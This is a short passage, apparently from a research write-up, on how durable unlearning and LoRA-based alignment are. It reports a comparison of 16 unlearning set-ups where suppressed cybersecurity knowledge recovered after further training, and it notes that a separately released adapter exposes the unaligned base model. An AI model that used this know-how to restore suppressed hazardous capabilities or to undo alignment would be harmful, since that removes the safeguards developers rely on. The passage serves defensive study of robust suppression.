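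How a developer suppresses a behaviour seems to matter more than how many weights are frozen. Xiao and colleagues compared 16 unlearning set-ups on the same model, using the cybersecurity questions. Each lowered accuracy to between 20% and 32%, but after further training, accuracy on held-out questions ranged from 28.5%, barely above guessing, to 57.7%, the original model's level. Accuracy recovered most after ordinary methods, and the most durable methods steered the changes away from dominant directions. LoRA and full fine-tuning both favour those directions by default, so a developer who wants lasting suppression probably has to change the training objective with either method.

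LoRA may still make dispositions from before alignment somewhat easier or harder to restore. A low-rank update acts along few directions, so later training may need to counteract only those. But LoRA can also make larger changes along them, which might take longer to reverse. A developer who releases an open model with the adapter as a separate file also gives users the unaligned starting model. Merging the adapter into the weights before release at least removes this easy way to undo the alignment.
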